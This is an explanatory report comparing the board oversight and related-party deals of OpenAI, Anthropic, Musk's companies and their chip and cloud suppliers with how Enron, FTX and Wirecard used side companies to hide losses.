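When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman was on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, have since joined both.

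OpenAI argues that the overlap avoids fragmented governance. Directors who attend the company's meetings do hear about its plans directly, while a wholly separate board might depend on summaries from the managers it was supposed to supervise. But the overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors.

Delaware's attorney general required at least two Foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Paul Christiano became the second Foundation director off the company's board when he was appointed in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline.

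If nobody has left in the meantime, the Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also vote on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, can raise an alarm but cannot remove anyone by themselves. A majority takes six votes, so at least four would have to come from directors who vote on both boards.

They have more direct power over model releases, through the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's staff assess the risks of a new model, and Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, under an agreement with California's attorney general that Stokel-Walker describes. Kolter, who chairs the committee, also attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information its directors get, according to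 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

On safety and security questions, the agreement also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, regards this rule as the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. Without it, a director could openly defend a risky release as good for profits. The rule may be hard to enforce, though, because a director can argue that the mission needs revenue to pay for research, and an outsider could rarely prove that this was not the real reason.

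Christiano makes the committee much more expert. He led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He also helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He seems likely to ask difficult questions. Enron's directors greatly trusted their managers, whereas Christiano has said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

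It is less certain whether the committee would act on the answers. Any members other than Kolter and Christiano must be directors who also sit on the company's board. Halting an important model might anger staff and investors, as Altman's dismissal did, although a delay would harm them less than losing their chief executive. Outsiders also have little to judge the committee by. Ellen Aprill, the non-profit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it does not have to publish much.

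### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic's outside directors mostly come from big business. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and later a deputy White House chief of staff under President Trump, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed all three. Its fourth appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, as loops noted.

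None of the three has made a career in AI research. The board's main AI expert is Dario Amodei, whom the others are supposed to oversee. As at Theranos, outside directors must judge claims about a technology they did not train in, but they have far more relevant experience than the Theranos board had. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Narasimhan is a physician, and drug companies regularly decide from trial results whether a product is safe enough to sell. He would probably know to ask what tests the staff had run and what could have gone wrong with them, but he might need outside experts to judge the answers.

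The trustees, who choose these directors, have become less specialised in AI safety. The first five, in 2023, included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. None of the four trustees in place in October 2026 came from AI safety, though Anthropic's registration statement lists it first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' lack of specialism may matter less than it seems, because they mainly need to choose good directors, and they can do that without evaluating a model themselves. But then at least some of the directors they choose should be able to evaluate one.

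Trustees hold no Anthropic shares, but they can have other reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* (2026). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company beforehand, but a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid conflict with its managers, much as an Enron director with a consulting contract might have had. Christopher Stubbs had a weaker connection to Anthropic before joining the trust. As an adviser at Harvard, he helped secure access to several AI models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

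Trustees have a formal right to advance notice of certain major actions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. This notice would give the trust time to act through its directors before the deal closed. Anthropic has instead covered the release of new models to customers in its safety policy. Under versions of that policy from 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model. They then had to send the trustees and the board their assessment of its dangerous capabilities before going ahead.

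Anthropic's trustees could learn of a dangerous release but had no right to veto it. If the managers persisted despite their objections, the trustees could press their directors to intervene or appoint new ones, which might take longer than the release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has more power because it can stop a model directly, although Anthropic's trustees have the advantage of not sitting on the board they are supposed to watch.

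### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

The boards of SpaceX and Meta can do little more than question Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who control the shareholder votes. SpaceX's directors have long included people close to Musk, such as the investor Antonio Gracias. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Gracias had not been independent of Musk in 2018, when he sat on the Tesla board that approved Musk's pay package. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in 2025 on other grounds.

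Most of Meta's directors are formally independent, and several have run technology companies. In 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a lawsuit in which shareholders accused them of failing to make the company obey a privacy order. They settled on the second day of the trial, so the court never ruled on how closely the board had supervised Zuckerberg.

Alphabet has had more scientific expertise on its board than the other two. The computer scientist John Hennessy became its chairman in 2018, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Frances Arnold joined the following year. But these directors oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and other businesses as well as AI research. Google DeepMind has no independent board. Its founders negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure that would have given it more autonomy, but the talks ended in 2021 without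 an agreement.

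## How did executives use side companies to hide losses?

A company that loses money must normally show the loss in its own accounts. The accounts of Enron, FTX and Wirecard depended on dealings with other companies that insiders ran or could influence. Enron dealt with partnerships that its own staff managed, FTX with the trading firm Alameda Research, and Wirecard with partner companies abroad.

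A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and its executives, directors or major owners, or firms they control. Many are harmless, as when a family business rents its office from the founder. But the person who should be getting the company a good price may profit from a bad one. An outsider can check a deal between independent firms by comparing their separate records, but the comparison proves little if the same people produce both sets.

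### The 3 percent rule and Chewco

In the late 1990s Enron was investing in projects that would earn little in their first years. More borrowing would have threatened the credit rating it needed for energy trading, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore put many assets and debts into special-purpose entities, separate legal entities set up for one financial purpose.

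A company must normally include the debts of an entity it controls in its own accounts. Accounting practice at the time allowed an exception if an independent investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3 percent of its capital, and if the investor's money stayed at risk throughout. An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider. It could borrow the other $97 million, even with the parent company's guarantee, and the parent could leave the debt off its balance sheet.

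*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for Enron's own board, found that the company had failed to meet even this low threshold in 1997. Enron wanted to buy a Californian pension fund's half of a joint investment fund for $383 million, but it needed a new partner to keep the joint fund's debt off its books, so its staff created a partnership called Chewco. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, first proposed to run Chewco himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, a subordinate too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, ran it instead.

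Kopper and Enron could not find an outside investor. Barclays lent Chewco's owners $11.4 million, nearly all of the required 3 percent. The loan documents called the interest "yield" so that Enron could treat the loan as an investment. But the bank demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which protected more than half of the money that was supposed to be at risk.

Enron and Arthur Andersen conceded in late 2001 that Chewco had never qualified to be left off Enron's balance sheet. The correction removed about $405 million of profit from the accounts for 1997 to 2000 and raised the debt reported for each of those years by more than $550 million. Kopper and his domestic partner had invested $125,000 and received more than $10 million. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether the original error was careless or deliberate, partly because Kopper would not discuss it. He pleaded guilty to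 conspiracy later in 2002 and admitted sharing money from Chewco with Fastow.

### Fastow's partnerships

In June 1999 Fastow proposed a partnership called LJM1, which he would manage and which would do business with Enron. A larger one, LJM2, followed in October, with about 50 investors, including banks and a pension fund. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from holding a stake in a firm that did business with Enron unless the chief executive found that the stake would not harm the company. Kenneth Lay made that finding and the board endorsed it.

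Two directors later said they had "applied" Enron's code of conduct rather than waived it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed out that all three proposals they approved, including one for an LJM3 that never operated, explicitly asked for a waiver. The board approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant. A month earlier, an accounting specialist at Andersen had written "Conflicts galore" to a colleague about the idea.

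The directors had a reason to agree. Fastow knew Enron's assets, so he could buy them faster and more cheaply than a stranger could, and Enron could always sell to someone else. Powers and colleagues accepted this as a possible and legitimate benefit. But Fastow also knew how urgently each part of Enron needed to sell, and he had power over some of the people who negotiated with him. The board relied on a series of controls to contain this conflict of interest.

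| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer approve every deal | Both took a narrow view of the job, and some deals apparently never reached them |
| Jeffrey Skilling also approves every deal | He said this was not his duty, and he signed few of the approval forms |
| Nobody who reports to Fastow negotiates for Enron | In at least 13 deals, Enron's negotiators reported to him |
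| The audit committee reviews the deals each year | The reviews reportedly took 10 to 15 minutes and used incomplete lists |
| The compensation committee reviews Fastow's earnings from LJM | The board did not ask him for the figure until October 2001, after press reports |

Most of these controls required Fastow's colleagues to stand up to him. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, reported to Fastow and said he complained to Skilling in March 2000. McMahon wrote in his notes for the meeting that he was under pressure to make deals against Enron's interests and that resistance affected bonuses. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron, and neither man told the board.

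Enron's staff sometimes succeeded in resisting LJM2's demands. LJM2 once asked for a fee of $1 million or more to hold some securities briefly, and Enron's staff offered $100,000. Fastow complained that their negotiator was pushing too hard. LJM2 accepted the $100,000 only after McMahon confronted Fastow, who was his boss.

The directors also had false information. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected to earn about 18 percent a year on its investments, but that October he gave LJM2's investors a figure of 51 percent. Powers and Troubh concluded that the board should never have approved a conflict that needed so many controls. Winokur took no part in judging the board because he had been one of its directors.

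Most of the directors whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed disagreed and said they would support a similar arrangement with suitable controls. Bids from other buyers might have been one such control, because they would have tested LJM's prices without relying on Fastow's colleagues. In March 2001 an Enron lawyer was still urging the company to look harder for other buyers.

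Some of the sales look more like short-term loans. In December 1999 Enron sold LJM2 most of a Polish power plant for $30 million and recorded a gain of about $16 million. Three months later Enron and an affiliated partnership bought it back for $31.9 million, although the plant had malfunctioned in a test and no other buyer had appeared. Enron bought back five of the seven assets it had sold to the partnerships in late 1999, and LJM made a profit on every one. Some of the repurchases may have innocent explanations, but LJM's unbroken profits suggest that it probably took on little risk.

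### The Raptor hedges

The Raptors were four special-purpose entities that Enron created with LJM2 in 2000 to hedge its investments in other companies. In a hedge, as with insurance, an outside party agrees for a fee to cover losses on an investment, so it needs money of its own. The Raptors' main asset was usually Enron's own shares, or rights to receive them.

In a simplified example with invented figures, Enron owns an investment worth $100 million. It gives a side company $100 million of Enron shares, and the side company promises to cover any loss on the investment.

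| | Value of the investment | Amount the entity owes Enron | Value of the entity's Enron shares | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100m | $0 | $100m | $0 |
| Only the investment falls | $60m | $40m | $100m | $0 |
| Both fall | $40m | $60m | $35m | $25m |

When only the investment falls, Enron reports no loss because the entity owes it $40 million. But no outsider has paid anything, and Enron is covering the loss with its own shares, although accounting rules generally forbid a company from counting a rise in its own share price as profit. If Enron's shares fall too, the entity can no longer pay what it owes.

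A high share price also let Enron hide more losses, which helped keep the price high. According to notes from a finance committee meeting in May 2000, the first Raptor "does not transfer economic risk", so at least some directors had a strong hint that it was not a real hedge.

LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor to meet the 3 percent rule. Before the hedging began, LJM2 was to get that money back plus a large profit, in most cases about $41 million in total. Enron supplied the cash for the first Raptor's payment by paying that Raptor $41 million for an option that would gain value if Enron's own shares fell. Once LJM2 had been paid, it had little reason to care whether the hedges were sound.

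It also had little reason to object when Enron and Fastow backdated the hedges. In about mid-September 2000 they agreed a hedge on shares in Avici Systems, a technology company, but dated it 3 August, when Avici's share price peaked at $162.50. By September the price was about $95. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened.

The third Raptor was weaker still. It held shares in The New Power Company, an electricity retailer that Enron had created, and it was supposed to insure Enron against a fall in those same shares. Any fall in their price therefore increased what the Raptor owed and reduced what it could pay. The shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November.

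By late March 2001 the Raptors were $504 million short. Enron's managers combined the Raptors' assets and added rights to more Enron shares, which allowed the company to record a loss of only $36.6 million. They apparently did not tell the board. Both Enron's shares and its investments kept falling, and in September Enron closed the Raptors at a cost of $710 million before tax. That charge made up most of the loss Enron announced the next month.

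Powers and colleagues calculated that Enron reported about $1.5 billion of pre-tax earnings from July 2000 to September 2001, not counting the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, it would have reported a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million.

The investigators also found that Fastow had gained at least $30 million from the partnerships. In one case, his family foundation invested $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. The money came from ending LJM1's first hedge, which relied on Enron shares. Fastow had assured the board that he would not profit from those shares. The true total may be higher, because the investigators could not compel anyone to hand over records and Fastow refused to answer most of their questions.

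Enron disclosed the partnerships' existence in its public filings, but the descriptions were hard to follow and did not reveal how much Fastow was earning. Enron also claimed in the filings that the terms were reasonable compared with those of deals with outsiders, apparently without any evidence.

### Alameda's privileges at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's majority ownership of both FTX and Alameda was public, but customers did not know that FTX's software treated Alameda differently from everyone else.

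FTX let customers trade with borrowed money and advertised a safeguard called automatic liquidation. A customer might put up $100, borrow $400 and buy $500 of bitcoin. If the price falls 15 percent, the bitcoin is worth $425, and the software sells it while there is still enough to repay the loan. Without an automatic sale, a fall of 30 percent would leave bitcoin worth $350 against a debt of $400. If the customer could not pay the missing $50, someone else would have to bear that loss.

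Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation, according to the *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) filed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States. Alameda's balance could also fall below zero, up to the limit of a credit line, so it could keep trading without the money to pay. The CFTC called the credit line "effectively limitless" and said it had let Alameda withdraw billions of dollars of customers' assets. Gary Wang, who had helped write the code, testified that the limit reached $65 billion.

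There can be honest reasons for some of this. Alameda was a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers can trade, and exchanges often give market makers credit. Bankman-Fried testified that he had asked for some protection after a software fault nearly liquidated Alameda, and that he had not known exactly what his engineers built. Wang testified that he had acted on Bankman-Fried's instructions. But a market maker does not need to withdraw borrowed customer money from the exchange, which is how Alameda could repay its own lenders and make long-term investments.

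FTX also hid the size of the debt. Customers had wired dollars to Alameda's bank accounts, which left Alameda owing FTX about $8 billion. FTX moved this debt to what its staff called the "Korean account", which had no label linking it to Alameda, according to The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says* (2022). Anyone who looked up Alameda's labelled accounts would have missed the debt.

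FTT, a digital token that FTX created in 2019, made Alameda look richer than it was. Holders paid lower trading fees, and FTX used part of its income to buy tokens back and destroy them, which supported the price. Alameda pledged some of its FTT as collateral for loans. The CoinDesk article that set off the run on FTX reported that FTT made up about $5.8 billion of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets. Alameda could never have sold that much at the market price, because few others were buying.

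The collateral had much the same weakness as the Raptors' shares, since its value depended on confidence in the business it was meant to protect. When a rival exchange, Binance, announced in November 2022 that it would sell its FTT, the price fell by more than three quarters within days. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), on the bankruptcy, includes a finding on the use of FTT to inflate Alameda's value.

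FTX also needed to explain why Alameda was receiving customers' deposits. According to the cryptocurrency writers Castor and Gerard, an FTX lawyer had a law firm draft an agreement in January 2021 covering Alameda's handling of FTX's cash, then turned the draft into a "Payment Agent Agreement". Bankman-Fried signed the agreement, backdated to 2019, for both companies that April.

He signed by hand because the company's usual electronic system would have recorded the real date. FTX gave the document to an outside auditor and showed it to investors who were considering a $400 million share purchase, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Recovers $7 Billion as Unnamed Lawyer Enters Debtors' Crosshairs*. FTX's new managers later found the original computer file, which showed when the lawyer had created it.

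FTX's leaders publicly described FTX and Alameda as separate firms. In August 2022 Caroline Ellison, who then ran Alameda, said it received no special treatment. In a 2023 report on the missing deposits, FTX's new management said the exchange had owed customers about $8.7 billion, according to The Block's *FTX.com exchange owed customers $8.7 billion, debtors say*.

### Wirecard's partners and trust accounts

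Wirecard's profit supposedly came from partner companies, the most important of which were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Prosecutors say Wirecard's real business had been losing money since at least 2015.

The trust accounts helped Wirecard hide invented sales. No customer pays for an invented sale, so unpaid bills often pile up until an auditor asks about them. Because the partners' commission supposedly went into the trust accounts, Wirecard could report cash instead of unpaid bills.

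For several years Wirecard's trustee was Citadelle, a small firm in Singapore. Prosecutors there accused its director of signing letters saying the firm held money that it did not. In late 2019 Wirecard switched to a lawyer in Manila, and the missing €1.9 billion was supposedly in his accounts at two Philippine banks.

To check this business, an outsider would have needed payment records from the partners and bank records from the trustee. The partners and the trustee were private and had no duty to answer questions from Wirecard's shareholders. *Financial Times* reporters visited the Philippines in 2019 and found that PayEasy, which a former Wirecard employee ran, shared premises with a bus company. Another partner's registered address was a family home. These facts were hard to reconcile with the large sums Wirecard reported, but they did not prove that the payments were invented, since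 a payment firm may need little office space.

Wirecard also lent real money, hundreds of millions of euros, to partners and other companies in Asia, much of it without security. One borrower, Ocap Management in Singapore, had a director who used to work for Wirecard. Insiders can use such loans to take money out of a company. A partner can also send the cash back as "commission", which makes an invented business look real. Markus Braun denies the breach of trust charges against him, which concern loans of this kind.

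In 2015 Wirecard paid a fund in Mauritius more than €300 million for a group of Indian payment companies. The fund had bought the main one shortly before for a small fraction of that price. Wirecard did not say who owned the fund, and a whistleblower alleged the following year that some Wirecard managers had secret stakes in it. If that was true, they were setting a price that Wirecard would pay partly to them.

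### The same people on both sides

Fastow was both Enron's finance chief and LJM's manager, and Bankman-Fried signed the payment agreement for both parties. The evidence about Wirecard is less settled. At the trial, Oliver Bellenhaus testified that insiders invented the partner business, while Braun maintains that they diverted its real proceeds. In either account, Wirecard employees could control what the partners appeared to earn or where their money went.

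Outsiders could not inspect the counterparty's records in any of these cases. Alameda published no accounts, and Wirecard's partners were obscure private companies. LJM2 refused to give documents even to the investigators Enron's board had appointed. Investors could see that the company was making money from the counterparty, but not whether the counterparty could pay or even had a business.

Theranos did not rely on such a counterparty. It published no accounts and had no large profits to explain, and Elizabeth Holmes's false claims mainly concerned the technology and future revenue. Her most important commercial partner, Walgreens, was a large listed company that she did not control. Investors who sued Theranos did allege that it secretly bought other manufacturers' laboratory equipment through a shell company. If so, the shell company hid Theranos's reliance on those machines rather than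 its losses.

The closest parallel was Holmes's relationship with Ramesh Balwani, the president of Theranos. They were a couple for years and lived together, but concealed this from investors. Balwani had also guaranteed a loan to Theranos in 2009, a related-party deal that helped the company. The relationship mattered more for its effect on oversight, because people who asked Balwani for a second opinion on Holmes's claims often didn't know he was her partner.

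## Do AI developers do business with their own leaders and investors?

OpenAI has signed agreements with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, owns shares, and Elon Musk's companies trade with and invest in one another. Most AI developers also buy chips or computing from companies that own part of them. These arrangements carry different dangers, though critics often treat them all as self-dealing. An executive who personally owns part of a supplier may gain from a deal that is bad for the developer. When a supplier such as Google invests in a developer, its money may come back to it as sales and make demand for AI look stronger than it is, even if nobody inside the developer profits improperly.

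### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman has long said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, but disclosures in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that he had more than $2 billion invested in companies that do business with it, according to GeekWire. Most of that was his stake of about one third in Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. The stake was worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. Altman chaired Helion's board for years and left it in March 2026.

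OpenAI signed an agreement in 2024 that would let it buy power from Helion in the future, and a second agreement followed in March 2026. When Altman testified in May 2026, Helion had no power to sell and OpenAI had not bought any.

The most serious claim is that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, as Berber Jin and Kate Clark reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2026. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, but OpenAI apparently never made the investment. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited the article in a letter to Altman, including its claim that some employees had avoided an internal chat about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

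At that price, Altman's third of Helion would have been worth more than $11 billion on paper, while OpenAI would have received less than 1.5 percent of the company. In June the investment firm Thrive Capital bought into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, less than half the proposed price, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, a Chinese summary of reports in the *Journal* and *The Information*. Thrive is also a large investor in OpenAI, so even the lower figure is not fully independent.

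Altman testified that he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When asked what that meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out suggesting the deal and choosing who will negotiate it. If the *Journal*'s account is right, Altman suggested the deal himself. OpenAI's negotiators would also have worked for him, much as some of Enron's negotiators reported to Andrew Fastow when they dealt with his partnerships.

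OpenAI's deal with the discussion site Reddit shows how hard it is to judge a recusal from outside. When OpenAI announced the deal in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on his part in negotiating the $200 million deal. Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Both accounts may be true, but few readers of the announcement would have guessed that he was involved.

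Altman was also an early investor in the chip company Cerebras. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras. Wallstreetcn reports that his stake rose more than sixfold in about half a year. His holding in Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life, was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI had built a model to help Retro design proteins. OpenAI said in 2025 that Altman had not been directly involved in that work, and that it does not base decisions on his other investments.

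OpenAI's main answer is that its board reviews such conflicts. The directors who took over after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 assigned these reviews to an audit committee. The chairman, Bret Taylor, said in 2024 that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments. Such reviews would fix a weakness, because the previous board reportedly knew little about what Altman owned, but OpenAI has not published the committee's decisions. Greg Brockman, the company's president and one of the few people senior enough to question Altman, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

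The House committee asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies and a briefing on the audit committee by 22 May 2026. Six Republican state attorneys general separately urged the SEC to investigate, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. They argued that state pension funds and savers with index funds would own OpenAI's shares after a listing, whether or not they trusted its chief executive. Neither letter is a finding of wrongdoing, and the attorneys general's request does not mean that the SEC has opened an investigation.

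### Musk's companies

Musk has often openly been on both sides of a deal. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, which he also controlled, in exchange for shares. Tesla, his car company, sells batteries to xAI and agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in it. The next month SpaceX bought xAI, again for shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

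No outside buyer tests the price in a share swap like this. At those valuations, xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had been worth half as much, their fair share would have been about a ninth, and SpaceX's other shareholders would have given away the difference. Musk would gain from overvaluing xAI only if he owned a larger part of xAI than of SpaceX.

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a non-binding proposal for the company to invest in xAI. More voted for it than against it, but so many abstained that it did not pass under Tesla's rules. The board went ahead with the investment two months later.

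When a company makes a deal with one of its own leaders, it can protect its other shareholders with a special committee, a group of directors who have no stake in the deal, hire their own advisers and can refuse it. Tesla did not form one in 2016, when it bought SolarCity, a solar panel company that Musk chaired and partly owned. Shareholders sued, and in 2022 a Delaware judge ruled that Musk had been too involved in the deal but that Tesla had paid a fair price. The state's supreme court upheld the ruling the next year. Special committees have been weighing a merger of SpaceX and Tesla in 2026, which is a better process than SolarCity's, but they will be useful only if their members are willing to refuse Musk.

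Shareholders who think a committee has failed may find it harder to sue than SolarCity's critics did. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. The following year, as Texas law allows, it limited the right to sue directors on the company's behalf to holders of at least 3 percent of its shares, which very few investors own. SpaceX, also a Texas company, said in its registration statement that it would use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, though these do not remove the requirement to have an audit committee of independent directors.

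### How a supplier's investment returns as revenue

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 under an agreement signed in March. Suppose Anthropic spends the whole sum on Google's computing, which costs Google $6 billion to provide. Google would then record $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, and still own the shares. It would in effect have paid $6 billion for a stake recorded at $10 billion.

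Nobody has lied in this example, and Anthropic has received computing it needs. But an investor who looked only at Google's sales might think outside customers had paid $10 billion for AI. If Anthropic can sell its models for more than the computing costs, customers' money gradually replaces Google's. Otherwise, the sales stop when the investment runs out, and the shares probably lose value at the same time.

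The suppliers' financing covers only part of what Anthropic has promised to pay them. The figures below come from the prospectus, as reported by Zinner, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding it Up*, and KSL in *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Financing agreed in 2026 | Financing as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
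| Google | At least $121 billion over about seven years | Up to $30 billion for shares | 25% |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Up to $20 billion, mostly for shares | 18% |
| Broadcom | $125 billion for a five-year chip lease | Up to $42 billion in loans | 34% |

Anthropic therefore has to get most of the money elsewhere. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and most of the money it raised by listing on the stock market came from investors who do not sell it anything.

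The terms could still hurt Anthropic in a downturn. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it uses less computing than it expected. But Google can defer some of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so Anthropic might receive less money from Google just when it receives less from customers. Amazon releases its remaining $15 billion in steps as computing capacity becomes available. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that at the listing, according to Zinner.

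Broadcom's loans are the most circular of these arrangements. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that under the contracts Anthropic cannot draw the loans in cash and can use them only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. The interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent paid this way would become about $1.56 billion of debt in five years. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's double role creates "potential conflicts of interest". Neither company commented further to Reuters, whose report KSL carried.

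### OpenAI's payments to related parties

In the first quarter of 2026, 45 percent of OpenAI's spending went to related parties, according to its confidential listing documents, which *The Information* reported on and Wallstreetcn relayed. Related parties also accounted for 72 percent of its cost of revenue, which is mostly the computing needed to run its models. OpenAI received $758 million of revenue from related parties, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and paid for $488 million of computing with its own shares.

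These percentages mostly show how much OpenAI depends on its investors. Accounting rules count a large shareholder as a related party, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing for years, owned about 27 percent of the company after the 2025 restructuring. The percentages are of little use in judging whether Altman or other executives profit from OpenAI's purchases.

*OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also committed to about $665 billion of future purchases, mainly of computing, that did not appear as debt on its balance sheet. Companies do not normally record debt for services they have not yet received. Enron's hidden debts were different because the money had already been borrowed, and Enron's accounts should have included much of it. OpenAI had no borrowing, so a reader who checked only that figure would badly underestimate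 its obligations.

### How the deals compare with the frauds

The suppliers differ most clearly from the side companies in the fraud cases. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD publish audited accounts and deliver computing or chips that developers use every day. They also keep records independently of the developers, unlike Wirecard's supposed partners. Amazon and Google cannot use their non-voting shares in Anthropic to approve their own contracts. Helion and Retro are private and harder to check, but OpenAI does not rely on either for its reported revenue.

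Disclosure is patchier. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings in 2026 and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Google's parent, for example, called Anthropic "a private company". Anthropic based its list of related parties on voting shares, which left out Amazon and Google. The prospectus describes their contracts elsewhere, but Anthropic blacked out many of the prices. Anthropic's investors can learn a good deal more about these deals than Enron's could about Fastow's partnerships, but they have to piece much of the information together themselves.

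There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has used these relationships to hide a loss. Wallstreetcn points to nearly $5 billion of losses that OpenAI assigned to outside partners in a data-centre venture. Companies ordinarily do this when they share ownership of a venture, and the accounts still show the full loss. Anthropic has reported a much larger loss than its operations produced because, as its valuation rose, it had to record a higher value for loans from Amazon that could convert into shares. This added $94.3 billion of charges in nine months. Mowshowitz considers the business itself profitable, with $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

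Amazon recorded gains on the same loans. At the end of September, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, a gap of $15.7 billion. Some difference is normal because the companies use different methods, but the gap shows how much Amazon's gains depended on judgement before Anthropic's shares had a market price. Reliance on judgement was also a weakness of Enron's profits on long contracts.

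The arrangement most like Enron's special-purpose entities is a company called AI XPV Platform. It borrowed $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Since 2019, American accounting rules have generally required a company to record a long lease as a liability once it starts using the equipment, though Forkast criticises such leases for keeping the equipment off Anthropic's balance sheet. Unlike at Enron's Chewco, outside lenders also put up real money, including $4.5 billion without any guarantee.

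Broadcom supports the other $30 billion of that debt, and the risk here does look a little like that of Enron's Raptors. Reuters expects Anthropic to be the largest customer for Broadcom's computing chips in 2027. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose sales and have to cover the lenders' losses at the same time. Unlike the Raptors, Broadcom has other large businesses to draw on.

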